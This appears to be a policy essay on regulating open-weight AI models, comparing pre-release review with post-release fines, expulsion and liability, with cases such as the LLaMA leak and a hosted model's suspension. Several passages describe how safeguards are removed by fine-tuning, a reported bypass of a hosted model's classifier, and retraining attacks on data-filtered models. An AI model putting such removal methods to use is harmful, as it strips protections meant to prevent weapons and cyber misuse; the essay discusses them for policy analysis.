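# Review before release or punishment after it: governing open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled

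## Open weights, industry bodies and the two moments at which a rule can act

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once people have copied the model, neither the developer nor a government can recall it. A penalty after release may hurt the developer, but the model stays in circulation. Regulators can require a review before release, rely on heavy penalties afterwards, or do both. Several recent proposals would give the job to a body that the AI industry funds and helps to run, under government supervision.

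### What publishing weights involves

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs approach what the developer wants. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights that performance also depends on a model's architecture and training procedure. But the weights hold what the model has learned, and they are the expensive part to produce.

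In practice, a model's weights are a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models released in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and it runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and anyone who downloads the file gets the result for free.

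Developers usually publish weights by uploading the file, along with a licence, to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead, because most developers keep back the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence terms.

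A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or another provider. The user types into an app, or a program sends a request over the internet, and the servers send back an answer. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. The operator can watch how people use the model, correct it for everyone at once, and withdraw it.

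An example of that last power came in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order had an effect because Anthropic controlled access to the models. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model could stop new downloads from the developer's own page but would not remove existing copies. OpenAI said that determined attackers could retrain its gpt-oss models for harm, and that it would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

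A cloud company may also run an open-weight model on its servers and sell access to it. That service can be shut down, but the model is still open-weight because the file is available elsewhere.

### Industry bodies and their supervisors

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member brokerage firms and is funded by industry fees. Membership is not voluntary in practice, since most brokers can hardly do business without taking part in FINRA, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. FINRA can fine a member that breaks its rules, order it to repay customers, suspend it, or permanently bar it from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t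 Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises FINRA. It approves or reverses FINRA's rules and hears appeals from FINRA's decisions, and a member that loses there can appeal to a federal court. Congress widened the SEC's powers over such bodies in 1975, after what the Cato Institute describes as gaps between their performance and what regulation required. Similar arrangements exist for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

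The question of open weights became practical in July 2026, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a FINRA-style standards body for the most capable models. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan under the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and later make passing them a condition of deployment in the US market for both open and closed models, so whoever drafts the rules has to decide what such a body does about a model that cannot be recalled.

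### Before release and after it

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1993) classified methods of enforcement by when they are applied, what type of sanction they use and who applies it. For open weights, timing matters most because the weights cannot be recalled once they are published.

Rules that apply before release vary in strictness. The mildest is a pre-release filing, in which the developer submits the model and its documents so that the reviewer knows what is coming. A waiting period adds time between filing and release for the reviewer to run tests and raise concerns. Under pre-clearance, the developer may not publish until the reviewer has approved the release or has let a set period pass without objecting. These requirements are easy to confuse, but they place quite different burdens on a developer. Filing the day before release takes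 some paperwork, while having to wait for approval may delay the release by months or prevent it.

After release, the available tools are sanctions such as a fine, a suspension, expulsion from the industry body, or court-awarded damages for people who were harmed. Some of these work differently when the weights are public. For example, suspending a hosted model takes it offline, but suspending an open-weight model can only mean restricting the developer, its own hosted service or its next release, because the industry body cannot control copies on other people's machines.

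Review before release and punishment after it depend on each other. A developer with an internet connection can upload the weights even if the reviewer has refused approval, so the refusal has force only if ignoring it carries a penalty, unless the reviewer takes physical custody of the file, which would be far more intrusive. Review also helps a court that has to decide two years later whether a developer was careless, because the job is easier if the developer had to file its test results before publishing.

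So a regulator that chooses advance review still has to choose penalties. The open question is which act they should attach to.

### Failing to file, defying a decision, causing harm

Suppose a rule requires developers of highly capable models to file 30 days before release and forbids them to publish if the reviewer objects. A developer can incur a penalty in three ways.

A developer can breach a filing rule by finishing a model and uploading the weights without telling anyone. The enforcer then has to show only that the rule covered the model and that no filing arrived, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the developer must file 30 days before release, the breach usually comes to light when the model is released. If it must file when training ends, the enforcer may discover the breach while the weights are still on the developer's servers, when a penalty can still influence what the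 developer does with them.

The developer can file, receive an objection from the reviewer, and publish anyway. Publishing on day 12 of the 30 days, before any decision, is similar because the developer has filed but has no permission. Thomas gives a hypothetical case in which a laboratory's model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk, the rules call for further tests before deployment, and the laboratory deploys without completing them. He would let the industry body suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. In such a case, the enforcer has good evidence that the developer knew what it was doing. The enforcer may also have to defend the objection, because a developer facing a large fine will argue on appeal that the reviewer was wrong.

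A rule can also act once a release has caused harm. For example, a stranger might retrain a copy of the model and use it in an attack eight months after a reviewer cleared it, or after a release that required no filing. The enforcer or the victim would then have to prove the injury and trace it back through everyone who copied and altered the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone else has modified an open-weight model. Liability may also not match the developer's conduct, since a developer that followed every procedure may still owe damages, depending on how the law defines fault, and one that followed none may owe nothing if no harm occurs.

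Much of the confusion in this debate comes from discussing "penalties" without saying what triggers them. The complaint that punishment comes too late fits a penalty for harm very well, but it fits a penalty for failing to file less well, because that penalty can be imposed before anyone has misused the model, and sometimes before anyone outside the company has it. But a penalty for failing to file does nothing about a developer that files promptly, waits out the review period and releases a model whose dangers the reviewer missed.

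### The case for acting before release

The argument for advance review is that punishment cannot undo a release. If a developer publishes a model that gives meaningful help to somebody trying to make a pathogen, the industry body can fine, expel or bankrupt the developer, but every copy of the model will still work. Damages cannot repair a mass-casualty event either. Thomas reaches the same conclusion from the AI companies' own warnings, arguing that if the harms they describe are irreversible and mostly beyond compensation, a regulator has to step in beforehand.

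Defenders of penalties answer that the threat of a penalty works before release. That is true, but the threat deters only a developer that expects to be penalized and to lose more than the release will bring in. It also gives limited protection against honest mistakes, because a developer that has tested its model badly and believes it safe expects no penalty. Fear of liability may push that developer to test more, but if it runs the wrong tests, it will still publish the model. A second reviewer could catch the error, but this can keep the weights private only if it happens before the upload.

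Advocates of review also think the stakes are rising. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He heads a company that competes with open-weight developers, which bears on how much weight his forecast deserves.

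Competitors are not alone in calling for testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining of the model for harm, among its priorities. OpenAI did a version of this for gpt-oss before releasing it, when the results could still have stopped the release. It trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and its internal safety group concluded that even these copies stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold.

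### The case for acting afterwards

The argument against review before release is that it burdens every developer it covers, although nearly all releases so far seem to have gone well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours caution about advanced open models, concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse has not yet occurred, but warns against taking this as proof of safety. If one in a hundred of the releases covered is dangerous, the developers of the other ninety-nine must still file for review, wait and risk a mistaken refusal.

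Review before release would delay the benefits of open weights. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study and adapt a published model, speakers of small languages can tune one to their needs, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data to anybody. Outsiders also find flaws that the developer missed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The think tank nevertheless wants independent risk evaluation before release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

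The burden would also fall unevenly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most small developers. The objection would then apply only to frontier models, which are often the ones users most want.

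Then there is the matter of what a refusal would achieve. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. OpenAI looked at this too, and found that on most of its biological tests one or more existing open models came close to its deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss. Blocking that release would have kept little out of anyone's hands. (The measure has a known weakness: a long run of small additions, each acceptable alone, can amount to a large one.)

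Finally, a reviewer has to decide when people know least about the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded in a 2024 report that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. NTIA also warned that, because most research looks at models that are already public, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models in question had been released. Supporters of advance review see that as a reason not to wait for the evidence. Opponents reply that a reviewer without evidence is guessing, and that a penalty for harm at least falls on developers whose releases caused harm.

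## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and what can still be undone

A downloaded model runs offline, with no account, key or connection to the developer. To recall it, the developer would have to find everyone who has a copy and get them all to delete it. Even a complete download log would not identify all of them, because people who download a popular model often pass it on.

### How copies spread

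The simplest way to pass a model on is to create a mirror by uploading the file again under another account or on another platform. With BitTorrent, a file stays available as long as someone with a complete copy is connected, even if every web page that mentioned it is gone. In April 2024, Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, a 281 GB download, by posting a torrent link on Twitter. Willison (2024), in *10th April 2024*, described this as the company's standard procedure by then.

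Many copies also differ from the original. Some users compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink a 281 GB file to about 70 GB, with some loss of quality. Others fine-tune a model and publish the result under a new name. Both changes alter the file, so a platform that searches for exact duplicates of a withdrawn model will miss these copies. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes ways to trace a model's ancestry or watermark its weights, but adds that people can get around them with some effort.

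Deleting the original page leaves all these copies in place. Revoking the licence changes what holders may lawfully do, which matters to a bank but hardly at all to a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Some licences cannot be revoked at all. The grant in Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, is irrevocable under its terms. A takedown notice can work only if the developer can identify the host and the host is willing or obliged to comply. A recall order under the EU's AI Act is also limited, because it binds the company that released the model but not others who hold copies.

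### Three attempts at withdrawal

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial research licence. Within days the whole model was online, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had uploaded a torrent, and that Meta did not deny the leak. CyberScoop soon found several torrents of the model.

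Meta's agent then sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright complaint about a single repository. GitHub applied the complaint, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, to that repository's whole network of 403 linked copies. The takedown worked on GitHub, but it covered only that website, and people could still share the model by torrent without one. In June the two senators were still complaining that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world". The case also shows a weakness in proposals to give weights only to vetted users, since one recipient who shares the file is enough to defeat the vetting.

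Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The copy that the user alpindale posted as *WizardLM 2 8x22B* was still on Hugging Face in July 2026.

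Microsoft already required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team's apology, which Android Authority reproduced, said that the researchers had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well. The rule failed because somebody forgot a step, even though a single company had full control of the file. A larger penalty would probably not have helped, but a lock that blocked uploads without the board's approval might have.

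The third case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Stanford researchers had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. In December 2023 one of them, David Thiel, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering such a version for download, leaving it only in the darkest corners of the internet. Runway took the model off Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining.

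After the removal, software that looked for Runway's page stopped working for people who had never saved the model. Nair, a developer of image-generation tools, explained that saved copies should still load and that everyone else could point their software at another copy. One such copy, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, is hosted under a community account. In November 2025 its page showed the figure 2.36 million, probably a count of recent downloads.

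Unlike the LLaMA torrents, that copy survives because Hugging Face has not deleted it, which it could do quickly. Thiel's remedy depended on the platforms, and here only the developer withdrew the model, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if the large platforms acted together.

Removing models from a platform may spread them to other sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models built to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organized an archive, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. If an industry body tries to be fair to developers by giving public notice before it orders weights taken down, it also gives everyone else time to download them.

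### Suspending a hosted model

A developer that controls access to a model can withdraw it and later restore it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, Bloomberg) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around the model's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

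The suspension stopped new use of the model and gave Anthropic time to work on a fix. The company trained a better classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, and says the new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the model came back, every user got the new classifier at once and could not opt out, even though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

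But Anthropic could not take back what Fable 5 had told users in its first three days, and the suspension did not affect other models. Anthropic says it found in tests that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers.

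A government that often suspends hosted models may push users towards open models, which it cannot suspend. Companies that build on a hosted model now know that they can suddenly lose access to it, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that they may need to turn to open models that they can own.

Had Anthropic published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have arrived three days later. WizardLM-2 had spread within hours.

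### Why safeguards in open weights do not last

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. The UK AI Security Institute says that training on a few dozen examples can undo current methods in minutes. A developer can supply a classifier like Anthropic's alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, and say that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

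A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's machine. Careful users will switch, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file.

A more promising idea is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first filtered the training documents to remove biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document. The milder one sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which let roughly half back in. The classifier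 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a version where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop.

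To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, the researchers retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly eroded circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards added after training.

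This is a real advance, but it may give a published model only limited protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand, and they put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training text. The data set behind their attack, together with its related tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That would deter an amateur, but once somebody has assembled such a collection, it can spread as easily as a model does.

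The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied by a user, and they answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project, which requires more. Other attacks might well work better. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing behaviour such as writing abuse, which does not depend on precise facts. It would probably be harder to apply to cyberattacks too, because finding a flaw in software uses much the same skill as ordinary programming.

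The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless ranks the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give the tester full access to the weights. Several of its staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so its ranking is not independent, although the institute also cites research by Anthropic with similar results. The timing is difficult for a regulator because a developer has to filter the data before training begins. A reviewer who receives the finished weights a month before release can check whether the developer did so, but requiring it then would mean requiring a new training run.

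### How much of a release is irreversible

Nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model, but running a very large one takes hardware that most people don't have. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take at least 18 processors of the kind that can run the larger gpt-oss model on its own. Most people will therefore use a model like this through a hosting firm, and they will lose access if the hosting firms drop it. Cutting off hosting does more to limit careless or amateur misuse than misuse by a government or a rich criminal group, which can still rent or buy the machines.

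Hosting firms may also decline to help. OctoAI went on offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft had withdrawn it, and advertised the fact.

Models also become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that a developer who withdraws a harmful model replace it with a safer one, so that users have a reason to switch, and notes that halting downloads at least slows the spread. Switching can take a long time, judging by Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy of the model, ZXC172 describes it as several major generations behind, yet the community copy still seemed to have a large following three years after the model first appeared.

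How much less dangerous a model becomes as it ages depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws in today's software is less useful to attackers once the software's owners have fixed those flaws, perhaps with the help of a newer model. Ageing reduces biological risks less, because a pathogen does not become less infectious when a better model comes out. Defences can still improve, and Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But such defences have to be in place before somebody misuses the model, and the company that published the weights usually does not control those defences.

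Irreversible access to a model is different from irreversible harm, and either can occur without the other. Access to WizardLM-2 is clearly permanent, but when OctoAI had a testing company run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped, the model scored 98.33 out of 100 (higher is better), compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so its figures deserve some caution, and toxicity tests do not measure weapons risks. Still, Microsoft seems to have permanently released a fairly harmless model by mistake. Conversely, a hosted model can be withdrawn, but a user who has already received working instructions for an attack will still have them.

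The case for review before release is strongest for models that could help cause severe harm, that many people can run, and that will stay dangerous even as defences improve. Being unable to recall published weights is not enough on its own to justify review.

A developer can also delay the irreversible step by offering a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of staged release. The government learned of the bypass of Fable 5 within three days of release, which suggests that even a short hosted period can expose problems while the developer can still act on them. It would not expose every problem, because users cannot freely retrain a hosted model, and retraining makes open weights hard to secure.

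## What fines and expulsion can deter when a release pays more than the penalty

The threat of a penalty deters a self-interested developer from releasing its weights only if the penalty it expects is greater than what it would gain from the release.

### The deterrence condition

The usual starting point is the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and money. He keeps the gain whether or not anyone catches him, but faces the penalty only if a court convicts him. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, so it fits a company reasonably well.

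Let B be what a developer gains by publishing a model's weights in breach of a rule, compared with its best lawful option. If it could have filed, waited a month and published legally, B is the value of publishing a month earlier plus the value of avoiding a possible refusal. Let p be the probability of punishment and S the penalty. A developer that judges a gamble by its average result expects to gain B − p × S from breaking the rule.

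The penalty also tends to arrive years after the payoff, and money lost later counts for less than money gained now. If d is the share of its value that the penalty keeps after this delay, the developer expects B − p × d × S. The penalty therefore deters the release only if

p × d × S ≥ B

The smallest penalty that deters a release is B / (p × d). If the penalty ceiling is lower than that, no lawful penalty is large enough.

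In an invented example, a developer values a release at $2 billion and estimates a 50% chance of being punished for it. It expects any penalty to come about two years later and discounts future money at 12% a year, so each dollar of the penalty counts as about 80 cents today. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected loss is about 40 cents per dollar of penalty, so the penalty would have to be at least $5 billion to offset the gain. If the law caps fines at 3% of annual turnover and the developer's turnover is $40 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. The developer's expected loss is then $480 million, which leaves it $1.52 billion ahead.

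Better enforcement cannot make this rule a deterrent. Even if punishment were certain and immediate, so that p and d were both 1, the developer would pay $1.2 billion for a release worth $2 billion. More investigators and faster courts help only when the maximum penalty exceeds the payoff.

The $1.2 billion cap also rules out one way of saving money on enforcement. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine only transfers money. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the product of p and S, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. In the example, cutting p to 0.1 would mean raising the penalty to $25 billion, far above the cap.

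Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that someone who likes gambling responds more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, and that the reverse is true of a cautious person. He cited two studies from the 1960s, covering seven American felonies, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Felonies like robbery are poor evidence about AI companies, but a startup whose investors expect most of their bets to fail may well behave like a gambler. In that case, the chance of punishment deserves more attention than the size of the penalty.

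Many companies would obey the rule even when a release pays more than the penalty. Becker's model allows for this through a separate term that includes a person's willingness to break the law. Reluctance to break the law is probably a large part of why companies follow rules that carry small fines. Whether the penalty exceeds the gain matters most for a developer that is tempted enough to compare them.

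### Ceilings in current law

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than the American state laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one that takes in €100 million a year could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

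The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act or for failing to cooperate, such as by refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. It can therefore punish a developer before anyone has misused the model. But it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. It must also keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise it. These protections are reasonable, but they delay the penalty and make the expected penalty smaller than the maximum.

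A cap based on a percentage of last year's turnover is also poorly suited to open-weight releases, because it depends on what the company earned before the release rather than what it hopes to earn afterwards. A developer that gives its model away may have little turnover, while the release raises the value of its shares or helps it sell something else later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An analysis for the California State Assembly says changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish required documents, make certain false statements, fail to report incidents or break their own published safety framework. If a developer's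 framework commits it to holding back a dangerous model, publishing that model could be a violation.

New York has made a similar cut in penalties. Its RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the same lower figures. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

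Both laws put additional duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would impose daily fines. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* puts the maximum at $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The higher rate comes to $90 million over 30 days and would take more than four and a half years to reach the $5 billion in the example. Daily fines suit a missing report because the developer can stop them by supplying it. It is less clear how to count the days when a developer has published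 weights it cannot withdraw.

The table applies each ceiling to the invented developer with $40 billion in turnover, assuming a single violation.

| Law | Most the developer can lose | Largest payoff this deters if p = 0.5 and d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.2 billion | $480 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $400,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $400,000 |
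| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill), later violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | $36 million |

One release might involve several violations, but under SB 53 it would take 5,000 violations to reach $5 billion. The state laws mainly require developers to disclose and report information. Their fines may be large enough to get a company to file the required documents, but they are far too small to stop a release that the company badly wants to make.

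Raising p, the chance of being caught, is still worthwhile for the smaller offences. The National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General has announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. The unit should make it harder to ignore the law unnoticed, but it doesn't change the $1 million and $3 million limits on penalties.

### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

Damages awarded by a court usually have no cap of this kind, but they often fail to deter because a party cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would treat one costing $30,000. Shavell's business example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He calls such a party judgment-proof even if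 it can pay part of the damages.

Being judgment-proof can lead a company to go ahead with something it should have left alone, and to take too little care while doing it.

Another invented developer illustrates the second effect. It has $1 billion in assets and a model that could cause $10 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 5% if the developer publishes now and 1% if it first spends $45 million on tests and fixes. The work would cut the expected harm by $400 million, so it is worth doing. But the developer can lose only $1 billion, so the work cuts its own expected damages by just $40 million, and it saves $5 million by skipping the work.

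This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Doing the tests then removes its liability, which is worth 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so the developer does them. A negligence rule can make a developer careful even when its assets fall well short of the harm. Shavell credits this point to Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983).

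That advantage is fragile, though. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that in real cases a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. If the developer does not pay for accidents that the tests would not have prevented, the tests again save it only $40 million, so it skips them. Open-weight developers can easily raise a version of this defence by arguing that an attacker would have used another model.

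A large technology company may be able to pay damages for all but the worst disasters, while a small laboratory becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of harm. A large company can also limit what victims can collect by publishing through a subsidiary that owns little besides the weights. Victims would then have to persuade a court to make the parent company pay. Sometimes the law limits liability. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan wrote, the US Oil Pollution Act capped it at $350 million for an onshore facility.

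### Harm that nobody can trace

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants that cannot pay from those that nobody brings to court. Escaping half of all lawsuits halves a developer's expected damages, whatever the size of the harm. Limited assets reduce what it expects to pay only if the damages exceed those assets. A developer of open weights may benefit both from escaping lawsuits and from having limited assets.

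Investigators can ask the operator of a hosted model for records of its misuse, but any records of a downloaded model's use are on the attacker's own machine. The policy analyst Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them. Investigators who find a poison or malware may see no sign that AI was involved. If they find a model on a seized computer, it may be a stranger's retrained version, and the attacker may also have used several other models and textbooks. The victim must still show that this model made a difference, and the developer will argue that the criminal is to blame.

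Legislators have also been reluctant to hold developers responsible for what criminals do. According to PYMNTS, an early version of the RAISE Act limited a developer's liability for harm inflicted by other people unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented it. An open-weight developer that warned in its own documents about deliberate retraining would have trouble denying that such conduct was foreseeable, but it would have ample room to dispute the other two conditions.

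The probabilities of clearing these hurdles multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that investigators discover that a model was used, and a 50% chance at each of three further steps: identifying the original model, proving that it contributed, and persuading a court to hold its developer liable. Then p is 0.075. If the case takes five years, d at 12% a year is about 0.57, and deterring a $2 billion release would take a penalty of roughly $47 billion. That penalty is enough only if the developer is certain the harm will happen. If the developer puts the chance of harm at one in ten, the required penalty is ten times larger.

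A penalty for breaking a release rule avoids most of this, because the enforcer only has to prove what the developer did. For such a penalty, p can be quite high when a well-known company publishes under its own name.

### What a developer loses by expulsion

An industry body can also expel a member. As a deterrent, expulsion is worth what the developer would have gained by staying, such as legal protection or access to customers who insist on certified models. Becker converts every punishment into a sum of money that the offender would find equally bad to lose, and the loss of membership can be roughly converted in the same way.

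Suppose membership adds $300 million a year to the profits of the developer with the $2 billion release. If the developer expects to stay in business indefinitely and discounts at 12%, those future profits are worth $2.5 billion today. Adding expulsion to the $1.2 billion fine brings S to $3.7 billion. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.8, the developer expects to lose only $1.48 billion, which is still too little to deter the release. But if p rises to about 0.68, the release no longer pays. With the fine alone, no improvement in enforcement could have made the release unprofitable.

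Expulsion can cost a company more than the statutory cap on fines and more than its present assets, because it takes away future earnings. This is an advantage over a fine only if the developer has a future in which membership is valuable.

Expulsion is less of a threat to a company near failure, which may not survive to earn the income it would lose. If it puts its chance of surviving each year at 50%, the same $300 million a year is worth only about $240 million to it. It probably cannot pay a large fine either, and a spectacular release may be its best hope of attracting new investors. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest for a developer with an unusually strong reason to take risks.

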